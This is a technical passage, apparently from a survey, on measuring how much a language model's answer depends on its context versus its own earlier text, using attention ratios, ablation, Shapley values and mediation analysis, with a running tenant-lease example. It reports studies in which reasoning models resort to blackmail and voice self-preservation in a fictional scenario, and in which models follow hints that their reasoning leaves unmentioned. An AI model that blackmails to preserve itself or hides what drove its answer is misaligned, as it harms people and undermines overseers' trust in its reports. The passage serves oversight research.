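The averaged ratio can mislead because it depends on the lengths of the answer and the document. If the head keeps giving 0.6 of its attention to the context and 0.3 to the generated text, the ratio rises from 0.02 after 10 generated tokens to 0.50 after 450. If the tenant had pasted a 100-token excerpt and the head had given it the same 0.6, the averaged ratio in the example would be 0.67 instead of 0.18. Irrelevant clauses in a long lease therefore lower the ratio, even if the head finds the relevant clause just as well. The summed ratio doesn't have this problem, but it falls steadily as the answer grows if attention is spread evenly over all tokens.

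### Attention sinks

The token with no useful content in the example is an attention sink, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Sinks usually form at the first token, which in many models only marks the beginning of the text. That study found that in sequences of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received more than half of the attention from the last position in all but the two bottom layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured 52% in GPT-2 Medium, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) measured almost 80% in a typical prompt for Llama 405B.

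Sinks are possible because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute at some position still has to put its attention somewhere. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The first token's value vector is very short, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the output. To use invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.04, less than the 0.1 contributed by a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors at the first token.

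The beginning marker counts as context, but including it can badly distort the result, because it often acts as an attention sink. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink, 0.1 on the other 900 context tokens and 0.1 on 100 generated tokens. With the sink included, the summed ratio is 0.90 and the averaged ratio is 0.50. Without it, they are 0.50 and 0.10. The head contributes little to the output, yet the summed ratio of 0.90 makes it look firmly grounded in the lease. Excluding the sink helps, but then a head that contributes little counts as much as one that contributes a lot. ALTI+ handles this better because it compares the vectors that reach the output, which reflect both the weights and the values.

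The sink may not be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews work on sinks in models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis that found structured, global information in the sink. If that is right, ignoring the sink would discard some of the context's influence, although the weight alone would not show which part of the context that influence came from.

Some newer models have much weaker sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero, so an idle head no longer needs a sink. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. But the gate acts after the softmax, so a head can give the lease a weight of 0.6 and still pass on almost nothing. The weights would look more sensible but still not show how much the lease contributed. Removing the sink also doesn't necessarily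 make a model read its context evenly. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that the strength of the sink and how evenly a model read its context varied independently, although their models had only about a million parameters and gating did not reproduce its published effect at that size.

In other recent models, most layers have no such weights to read. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that Moonshot released in November 2026. Sixty-nine of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for each token. The other 24 layers attend to at most 2,048 selected positions at a time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar design, with three linear layers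 for every layer of full attention. A lookback ratio for these models would cover about a quarter of the attention layers.

### Dilution as the text grows

Because the weights sum to one, attention to any fixed piece of text tends to shrink as more text arrives. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, call this attention dilution. They studied prefixes, which are short texts such as "Very positive:" that steer the tone of what follows. If the scores before the softmax have the same distribution at every position, a prefix of $l_{\text{pre}}$ tokens in a sequence of $l$ tokens has an expected attention of

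$$\mathbb{E}[A_P]=\frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

By this formula, a 60-token lease clause would get 20% of the attention in a conversation of 300 tokens and 2% in one of 3,000. Real scores differ between positions, but Yang and colleagues prove that the share still falls in proportion to $1/l$ or faster as long as the prefix's advantage over other text stays bounded. So even if a head scores the clause much higher than other text, the clause's share will eventually shrink unless that advantage keeps growing. They also found that the attention prefixes received in GPT-2 Medium closely fits the curve $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the generation step and $C$ and $D$ are constants.

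The prefixes lost some of their effect over the same stretch. With one control method, 92.5% of the first halves of 512-token texts had the requested sentiment, but only 74.9% of the second halves. Yang and colleagues then raised the prefix's scores by an amount that grows with the length of the text. Accuracy for whole texts rose from 89.1% to 94.3% at 512 tokens, and from 96.1% to 97.7% at 64. The gain was larger for the longer texts, as expected if dilution weakens the prefix. The extra attention probably also made the writing less fluent, since the texts became less predictable to another language model.

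A year earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for the same effect in conversations. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the user's message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's, an effect called instruction drift.

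They also tracked the summed attention on the system prompt in one head of LLaMA2-7B. It stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If dilution were the only cause, attention would decline smoothly, depending only on the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues found such a decline within a single text. The two studies used different models, and one head may not be typical, so it is hard to say which pattern is more common.

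Li and colleagues describe the link between attention and drift only as co-occurrence, and they measured the two in models of different sizes.

One experiment tested whether attention plays a causal part by raising the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, for example, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. For the same drop in score on a general knowledge test, this kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. More attention to an instruction thus seems to make a model follow it more closely. This doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, since the boost could also offset a problem with some other cause.

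If the lease's share of attention falls from 20% to 2% over a long conversation, the model may not be using the lease, or the share may have fallen only because the conversation got longer. To tell which, an overseer would need to know what share a lease normally gets in a conversation of that length when the model uses it.

### Does attention measure influence?

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before today's chatbots existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested small recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then applied a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

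Neither held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On one set of newsgroup posts, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

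Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. They argued that the network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in weights it would never produce shows little about the ones it does produce. They also argued that another possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. On two news datasets, a network with uniform attention did almost as well as one with learned attention, so changing the weights there could not show much.

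Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simpler network that looked at each word separately. On IMDB, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the original. This is good evidence that learned attention carries information about which words matter. But they found the correlation results convincing. Those results matter most for dividing responsibility between context and prior output, because a share is supposed to measure how much each part contributed.

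It is less clear how far they apply to current models, since neither study tested a transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons suggests that transformers could have the same problem. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention was probably more informative there because each position held information about only one word. In a transformer, every layer mixes information between positions, so a late layer that attends to the model's own words may be picking up information that earlier layers moved there from the lease.

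*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to score inputs when gradient and relevance methods exist for that purpose. One reason is that attention takes less computation, and another is that the other methods give different scores to the same inputs. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

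### What a trained classifier can fix

The Lookback Lens avoids some of these problems because it fits a separate coefficient for each head. It can give an idle head a coefficient near zero, and its constant term removes the need to decide which ratio is neutral. Some heads had negative coefficients, meaning that more attention to the model's own text went with factual answers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. The detector trained on questions scored 82.8 on summaries when it used the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign, but 75.4 when it used only the 100 with the most positive coefficients. A single average over all heads would treat all attention to prior output as a warning.

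The classifier might also have learned to detect position in the answer, a simpler signal than grounding. The lookback ratio changes with position, and the sound spans in the training data included all text before the first hallucination, so position alone could help identify them. A second experiment makes it unlikely that the classifier relies on position alone. Chuang and colleagues had the model sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that the classifier scored highest, and repeated this until the answer was complete. The share of correct summaries on another news dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Position could not have helped the classifier choose between the eight candidates, because they all start at the same place.

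However, training cannot turn the detector's output into a share, because the detector estimates the probability that a span is factual. Its training labels came from comparing the answer with the document, so they record whether the document supports the answer, not whether it contributed to it. An answer of 60 that came from Delaware law would still get the label "factual". The detector also treats the context as one block, so it can't separate the lease from the tenant's claim.

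Classifiers can also mistake matching text for the source of an answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested classifiers trained to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's training. Their performance dropped when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. For example, a classifier might trace the answer 30 to an unrelated 30-day deposit clause in the lease when the model took the number from training.

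A different training target would address part of this. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* uses each head's attention to predict how the output would change if the model could not attend to a given region of an image, and AT2 takes a similar approach to text. Both estimate contribution, but training the predictor requires first measuring the effects of many removals.

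## Removing or replacing text and watching the answer change

An overseer can test whether the answer depended on the lease by deleting the lease and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers call this ablation when they remove or mask a piece of text and measure how the output's probability changes. It is a counterfactual test because it compares the model's behaviour on the real input with its behaviour on an altered one. Most versions need only the model's token probabilities, not its attention weights or gradients.

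The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one piece at a time. For a response $Y$ and a context $C$ divided into pieces $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the score of a piece is the drop in the response's log-probability:

$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid C)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus c_i)$$

If "60" has a probability of 0.9 with the lease clause and 0.3 without it, the clause scores $\log(0.9/0.3)=1.10$. A fall from 0.09 to 0.03 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

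*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns these scores into shares, counting only the positive ones. With $k$ pieces, any piece with a share of at least $1/k$ counts as support from the context, and the method attributes the other pieces to the model's training. If no piece has a positive score, all the shares are zero, which leaves open the possibility that the answer came from training. But if one piece scores 0.01 and the others score zero, that piece gets a 100% share.

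Leave-one-out needs one pass through the model per piece, so long documents take many passes. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that far fewer passes can be enough, and that the number depends on how much error the user accepts, not on prompt length. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as tokens fade out, and their experiments with a small Llama model were consistent with that assumption.

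### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many pieces at once. It divides the context into sentences and keeps or drops each one with probability one half. The response stays as it was, and the model only recalculates how probable that response is, given the sentences that remain. After a number of such trials, ContextCite fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

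Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original response, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This also keeps the number of trials low, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

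To explain a single statement, ContextCite holds fixed everything the model wrote before that statement. The lease's score for "60" in "Your lease requires 60 days" therefore measures direct influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two tests. The top-k log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring pieces together:

$$\text{Drop}_k=\log p(Y\mid C)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus\text{top-}k)$$

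A larger drop means that the method found more important pieces. The linear datamodeling score, which comes from work on tracing predictions back to training data, checks the other pieces too. To calculate it, researchers remove random subsets of the pieces, add up the scores of those that remain, and find the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A correlation of 1 means that the sums rank all the subsets correctly.

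With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on summaries and two kinds of question answering. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, so an overseer can't assume attention will work on a new model. ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores were lower when the pieces were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

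Both tests treat the effect of removing text as the ground truth. For $k=1$, leave-one-out gets the highest possible drop by definition. A method can therefore do well on these tests and still mislead if that effect doesn't reflect how the model used the text.

### Learning the effects in advance

Thirty-two extra passes per answer may be too expensive for routine use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move most of the cost into a training stage that happens only once. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each attention head and scores a piece of text $s$ by a weighted sum:

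$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h\theta_h A_h(s)$$

$A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients come from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 passes. AT2 can attribute a new answer using only that answer's attention weights, and calculating the scores takes less than half as long as one pass.

AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each answer using many removals. It also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Its coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

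Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also applied AT2 to a model's own reasoning, which they call thought attribution. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and scored the reasoning and any context together. Adding up the scores separately for the context and the reasoning would give each one's share. But AT2 is trained only to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual effects within each example, and correlation ignores the overall size of those effects. AT2 can therefore rank the sources of an answer without showing whether any of them affected it much.

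### With and without the documents

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, begin with the answer instead. Their method, MIRAGE, first looks for the words in the answer that depend on the documents. At each token it compares the model's predictions with the documents $c$ and without them, given the same question $q$ and the same preceding words of the answer:

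$$m_i=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot\mid q,c,y_{<i})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid q,y_{<i})\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. In its basic form, MIRAGE selects tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. Because this cutoff is relative to the answer's own scores, MIRAGE may select tokens even in an answer that hardly used the documents.

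For each selected token, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have predicted without the documents. It uses gradients to find the words in the documents that favour the actual token over this alternative. After "Your lease requires", for example, the model might predict 60 with the lease and 30 without it, and MIRAGE would look for the words in the lease that favour 60 over 30. Because the preceding words stay in place, the method measures the documents' direct influence on the token.

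In a test on answers in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human judgements 83.4% of the time on average. A much larger model trained to judge whether one text implies another reached 84.2% with machine translation. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so the result is only indirect evidence that MIRAGE finds the documents the model used.

### Removing the model's own text

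The same idea works for text the model wrote. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a model's reasoning determine its final answer. They used 20 solutions to difficult maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

One of their methods is resampling. To test a sentence $S_i$, they go back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence $T_i$ and new reasoning after that. They keep the continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, and compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that include $S_i$:

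$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\text{answer}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(\text{answer}\mid S_i)\big]$$

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, and calculations had smaller ones. In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in correct answers at that sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect the sentence's role because the model had not yet done the calculation.

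Bogdan and colleagues' other causal method, attention masking, leaves the text unchanged. It stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence and estimates that sentence's direct effects by measuring how the predictions for each later sentence change. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this correlation substantial, since the methods measure different kinds of effect and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for one method to replace the other.

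Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also keep the text fixed, but they include the input. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the input into units $x_s$ and the output into units $y_t$, usually sentences. It removes one unit at a time and recalculates the log-probability of every later output unit. It then fits a linear model for each output unit, where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing:

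$$\log p(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

With only single removals and no penalty on large coefficients, the coefficients equal the leave-one-out drops. A variant that also removes random pairs did slightly better in most tests.

AttriCoT's coefficients give a context share directly, which Wei and colleagues call the input fraction:

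$$\text{context share}_t=\frac{\sum_s|\alpha_{s,t}|}{\sum_s|\alpha_{s,t}|+\sum_{\tau<t}|\beta_{\tau,t}|}$$

Wei and colleagues also calculate an input ratio, which uses averages instead of sums. In four reasoning models, this ratio started high, fell, and then generally rose again to a peak between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the output. They suggest that the models return to the problem to check an answer, but have not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, a model whose context share falls early in its reasoning may still return to the context later.

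In tests that removed the highest-ranked units, AttriCoT caused larger drops in log-probability than attention masking in nearly every comparison. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 and masking 196 for one model, and 167 and 161 for another. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because AttriCoT also scores units by removing them and measuring log-probability, while the masking method measures changes in the whole distribution.

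AttriCoT and resampling measure different things. Suppose the assistant's reasoning includes the sentence "Month-to-month tenancies usually need 30 days" and ends with "So the answer is 30." AttriCoT measures how much less likely that exact conclusion would be if the earlier sentence were missing and everything else stayed the same. Resampling measures how often the assistant would still conclude 30 if it had written something else at that point and continued freely.

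### The lease and the earlier answer

Suppose the overseer tests the lease and the assistant's earlier answer of 30 together. (Removing whole assistant turns from real conversations is a matter for the section on lock-in.) The table gives invented probabilities that the assistant now answers 60:

| | Earlier answer present | Earlier answer absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease present | 0.60 | 0.90 |
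| Lease absent | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With both texts, the probability is 0.50 higher than with neither. How much of this comes from the lease depends on which text the overseer removes first:

| Order | Effect of the lease | Effect of the earlier answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the lease first | +0.58 | −0.08 | +0.50 |
| Remove the earlier answer first | +0.80 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Average of the two | +0.69 | −0.19 | +0.50 |

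The order matters because the two texts interact. The earlier answer can lower the probability of 60 substantially only when the lease has raised it. Calculated from absolute values, the self share is 12% in the first order and 27% in the second. Leave-one-out avoids choosing an order by always starting from the full conversation, but its scores, +0.58 and −0.30, add up to 0.28 instead of 0.50.

The last row is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over orders as the Shapley-Shubik method does. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the general formula for a piece $z$ in a set $D$ of $N$ pieces:

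$$\phi_z=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the result when only the pieces in $S$ are present. The bracket is the difference that $z$ makes to $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $z$. The values always add up to the total, but treating all orders equally is a convention rather than a finding about the model. The average may also be the wrong number to use for a particular decision. A tenant deciding whether to start a fresh conversation with the lease needs to compare 0.60 with 0.90, rather than use the average of −0.19.

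The interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, which ContextCite uses, the lease contributes 4.30 or 4.39 depending on the order, and the earlier answer contributes −1.69 or −1.79. The four probabilities are the same as before, but the order now hardly matters, and the self share is 28% or 29%.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because the number of subsets doubles with each added piece of text. Xiao and colleagues replace the language model with a simpler predictor, which finds similar passages in the context and predicts the next token by a vote among them. Its Shapley values are exact and fast to compute, but they describe the simpler predictor rather than the language model. Another approach estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, a standard estimator of this kind, and found that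 ContextCite identified more influential sentences, especially with few trials.

### Unnatural inputs

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. In the tenant's conversation, deleting the assistant's first reply would leave two user messages in a row, and the model's answer might change because of that as well as because of the missing 30.

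AT2 and attention masking leave the words in place but hide them from the model. This avoids gaps in the text, but the model still processes something unlike its training data. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their masking method.

Replacing a fact usually leaves a more natural text than removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, change it throughout the passages, and ask the model again. The model used the passages if its new answer contains the changed value, and relied on its training if it repeats the old one. In the lease, an overseer could change every 60 to 45. An answer of 45 would show that the assistant read the lease, and an answer of 60 would suggest that it relied on Delaware law.

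The result still depends on the replacement. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of the cases they could decide, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, gave the true one and disputed the source. So an implausible replacement may make a model look less dependent on its context than it normally is.

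### Redundant sources

Suppose the lease sets the 60-day period in a clause and repeats it on a summary page. The model answers 60 with probability 0.9 if either passage is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, although the answer depends on the lease. The Shapley value gives each 0.4, half of the total effect.

ContextCite also gives each copy half of the effect, measured in log-odds, if it has enough trials and LASSO doesn't shrink the weights. It does worse with more copies. With five, a random trial removes all of them only one time in 32, so ContextCite will often detect no effect. Even with unlimited trials, each copy would get a sixteenth of the effect, and the five together less than a third. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail in such cases and suggest checking its predictions on a few extra removals.

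Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, arguing that repeated text should get less credit. In their view, if two people give the same directions to a café, the first should get most of the credit and the second almost none. Their score, RISE, measures only what a piece of text adds to everything else in the context. But they prove that it gives exact duplicates zero each, so the first person gets no credit either. For the lease, it is probably safest to remove every statement of the 60-day period at once, which requires finding them all first.

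Redundancy may also explain another result from Abbas and colleagues. They used their replacement test to label which answers came from the passages and which from training, and then checked whether leave-one-out could tell them apart. Its AUROC was between 0.541 and 0.667 for the six models, where 0.5 is chance. Each question came with five passages, so deleting one could leave the same date in another, whereas the replacement test changed every copy. Knowledge from training acts like one more copy, which no deletion can remove. (The section on ignored evidence returns to this.)

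### Rescoring or generating again

ContextCite, MIRAGE and AttriCoT all rescore text that the model has already written. Suppose the overseer deletes the lease and rescores "60" after the words "Your lease requires". The assistant would probably never have written those words without a lease. If it could start its reply again, it might write "In most states, landlords must give 30 days' notice." Rescoring measures how much the number depends on the lease given that opening, and generating again measures how the whole reply would change. (The next section deals with influence that passes through such intermediate text.)

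When a researcher removes a sentence from a model's reasoning and lets the model continue, the same idea can come back later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that this happened often in a fictional scenario where reasoning models may resort to blackmail. They therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Planning statements had larger effects once they were completely gone, although all types of sentence had seemed about equally important under the ordinary resampling measure.

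Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting new sentences, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another solution, changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. If an overseer writes "I should check the lease again" into the assistant's reasoning and nothing changes, the model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit.

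Generating again also takes far more compute. With 100 continuations per sentence, a solution of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. AttriCoT needs one pass for each unit of the input and output, perhaps 150. Sampling also adds noise. If half of 100 continuations end in 60, the standard error is five percentage points, so a small effect of the lease could easily go unnoticed.

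## Context that reaches the answer through the model's own text

Suppose the assistant replies to the tenant in two sentences. It first summarizes the lease ("The landlord must give 60 days' notice") and then concludes ("So the answer is 60"). An attribution method gives the lease 20% of the credit for the final number and the summary 80%, so the answer seems to rest mostly on the model's own words. But the summary has sources too. If the same method gives the lease 90% of the credit for the summary and the tenant's question the other 10%, the lease's share of the answer over both routes is

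$$0.2+0.8\times0.9=0.92$$

The remaining 0.08 goes to the tenant's question. The same scores therefore give a self share of 80% before tracing and zero after it. Taking the 80% as proof that the lease didn't matter would be Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy.

The 0.2 represents the lease's direct influence, with the summary held fixed. The 0.92 represents its total influence, with the summary free to change, but it is only a rough estimate because it comes from multiplying shares, without having the model write a different summary.

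### Mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl set out in 2001, measures the two routes by experiment. It splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the lease, and the mediator is the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Let $x$ be the conversation without the lease and $x'$ the conversation with it. The model writes reasoning $r$ in the first case and $r'$ in the second, and $p(x,r)$ is the probability that it then answers 60. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are averages over many examples:

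$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x',r)-p(x,r)\big],\qquad \mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,r')-p(x,r)\big]$$

The direct effect adds the lease but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote without it. The indirect effect leaves the lease out but swaps in the reasoning that the model wrote with it. With invented probabilities of the answer 60:

| | Reasoning written without the lease | Reasoning written with the lease |
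| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease absent | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Lease present | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.60. Their sum, 0.90, is larger than the total effect of 0.85 because the lease adds less when the reasoning already favours 60. ContextCite and similar methods hold fixed the text that the model wrote, so they compare the two rows of the right-hand column, where the difference is 0.25. Adding this version of the direct effect to the indirect effect gives 0.85. Both versions hold the reasoning fixed, so a study of direct influence needs to state which reasoning it kept.

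Two of the four cells never occur in normal use. In the top-right cell, for example, the model reads its own remarks about a lease that isn't in the conversation. This is the problem of unnatural inputs again, and it could distort either effect.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to models that are now long out of date. They altered questions slightly, for instance by replacing Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", and then paired each version of a question with the reasoning for the other. On school maths problems, ChatGPT lost 56.3 points of accuracy when it got the wrong reasoning and 1.0 when it got the wrong question. GPT-4 lost 21.0 and 30.0 points respectively. GPT-4 also changed its answer only 30% of the time when it had to continue from altered reasoning. A small indirect effect, meaning that the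 reasoning has little influence on the answer, isn't necessarily a fault, since a stronger model may be able to work the answer out again from the question.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave small Llama and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, its reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, in every combination of model, dataset and hint type. One explanation is that the hint affects the answer directly and the reasoning only justifies that answer afterwards.

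The mediation analysis suggests that this is at most a partial explanation. The professor hint had a statistically significant indirect effect on the hinted answer's probability, through reasoning that never mentioned the hint, for all three models on all three datasets. This indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma. A hint in the question's metadata that gave the answer acted mostly directly, while a subtler hint that marked answers with black squares acted mostly through the reasoning.

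In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect. The reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its usual reasoning did. A split into positive shares could not represent a negative effect.

Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but a manual check found that it caught only 31% of the mentions, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint probably did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on cases in which none of the hint's words appeared, and those findings held.

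The tenant's "I'm sure it's 90" is a hint of much the same kind, so it could shape the assistant's reasoning without appearing in it. (The next section takes up sycophancy that travels this way.)

### Tracing through a graph

Mediation analysis treats the reasoning as one block, so it can't identify which sentence carried the lease's influence to the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces that influence piece by piece. Its method, CAGE, can use any attribution method that scores all earlier text, both the prompt and the model's output.

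CAGE first runs the chosen method on every generated token, or on every sentence to save time. This gives a table $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the score of piece $j$ for the later piece $i$. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(T_{ik},0)}$$

Each generated piece now has incoming shares that add up to one. The table describes a graph, with the pieces of text as nodes and the shares as weighted links. To trace a piece back to the prompt, CAGE adds up every route through the graph:

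$$R=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the routes with one piece in between, $A^3$ the routes with two, and so on. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it. In the lease example, $A$ contributes 0.20 and $A^2$ contributes 0.72, which add up to the 0.92 from before.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems into which they had inserted useless sentences. They counted how many of the necessary sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than attribution without tracing in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The measure assumes, by convention, that all necessary sentences deserve about the same credit. CAGE also did better in all their deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked prompt sentences and rescore the original output. The gains there were smaller, averaging 16%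 on the maths problems.

The traced shares of the prompt always add up to one, so they show how much each part of the prompt contributed relative to the others, but not how much the answer rests on the prompt as a whole. Before the lease arrived in the tenant's conversation, for example, the assistant wrote "30 days" from a default it had learned in training. CAGE would still divide credit for that sentence among the earlier pieces of text, and following them back would end at the tenant's question and the system prompt. The traced context share would be 100%, as it would be for any other answer. Tracing can restore credit to the lease that would otherwise go to the summary, but it also credits the prompt with what came from training.

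The graph also leaves out links from text that made a later sentence less likely, as the assistant's old answer of 30 might. Walker and Ewetz exclude these negative links because multiplying them along a route made the totals unstable. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for following influence, and do not claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation.

### How many steps to follow

CAGE adds up all routes, but some methods trace influence back only a limited number of steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlashTrace, another 2026 method, as one of these. Suppose the assistant quotes the lease, summarizes the quotation, compares the summary with the tenant's claim and then answers. This route has four steps, so a method that stops after two would not reach the lease along it.

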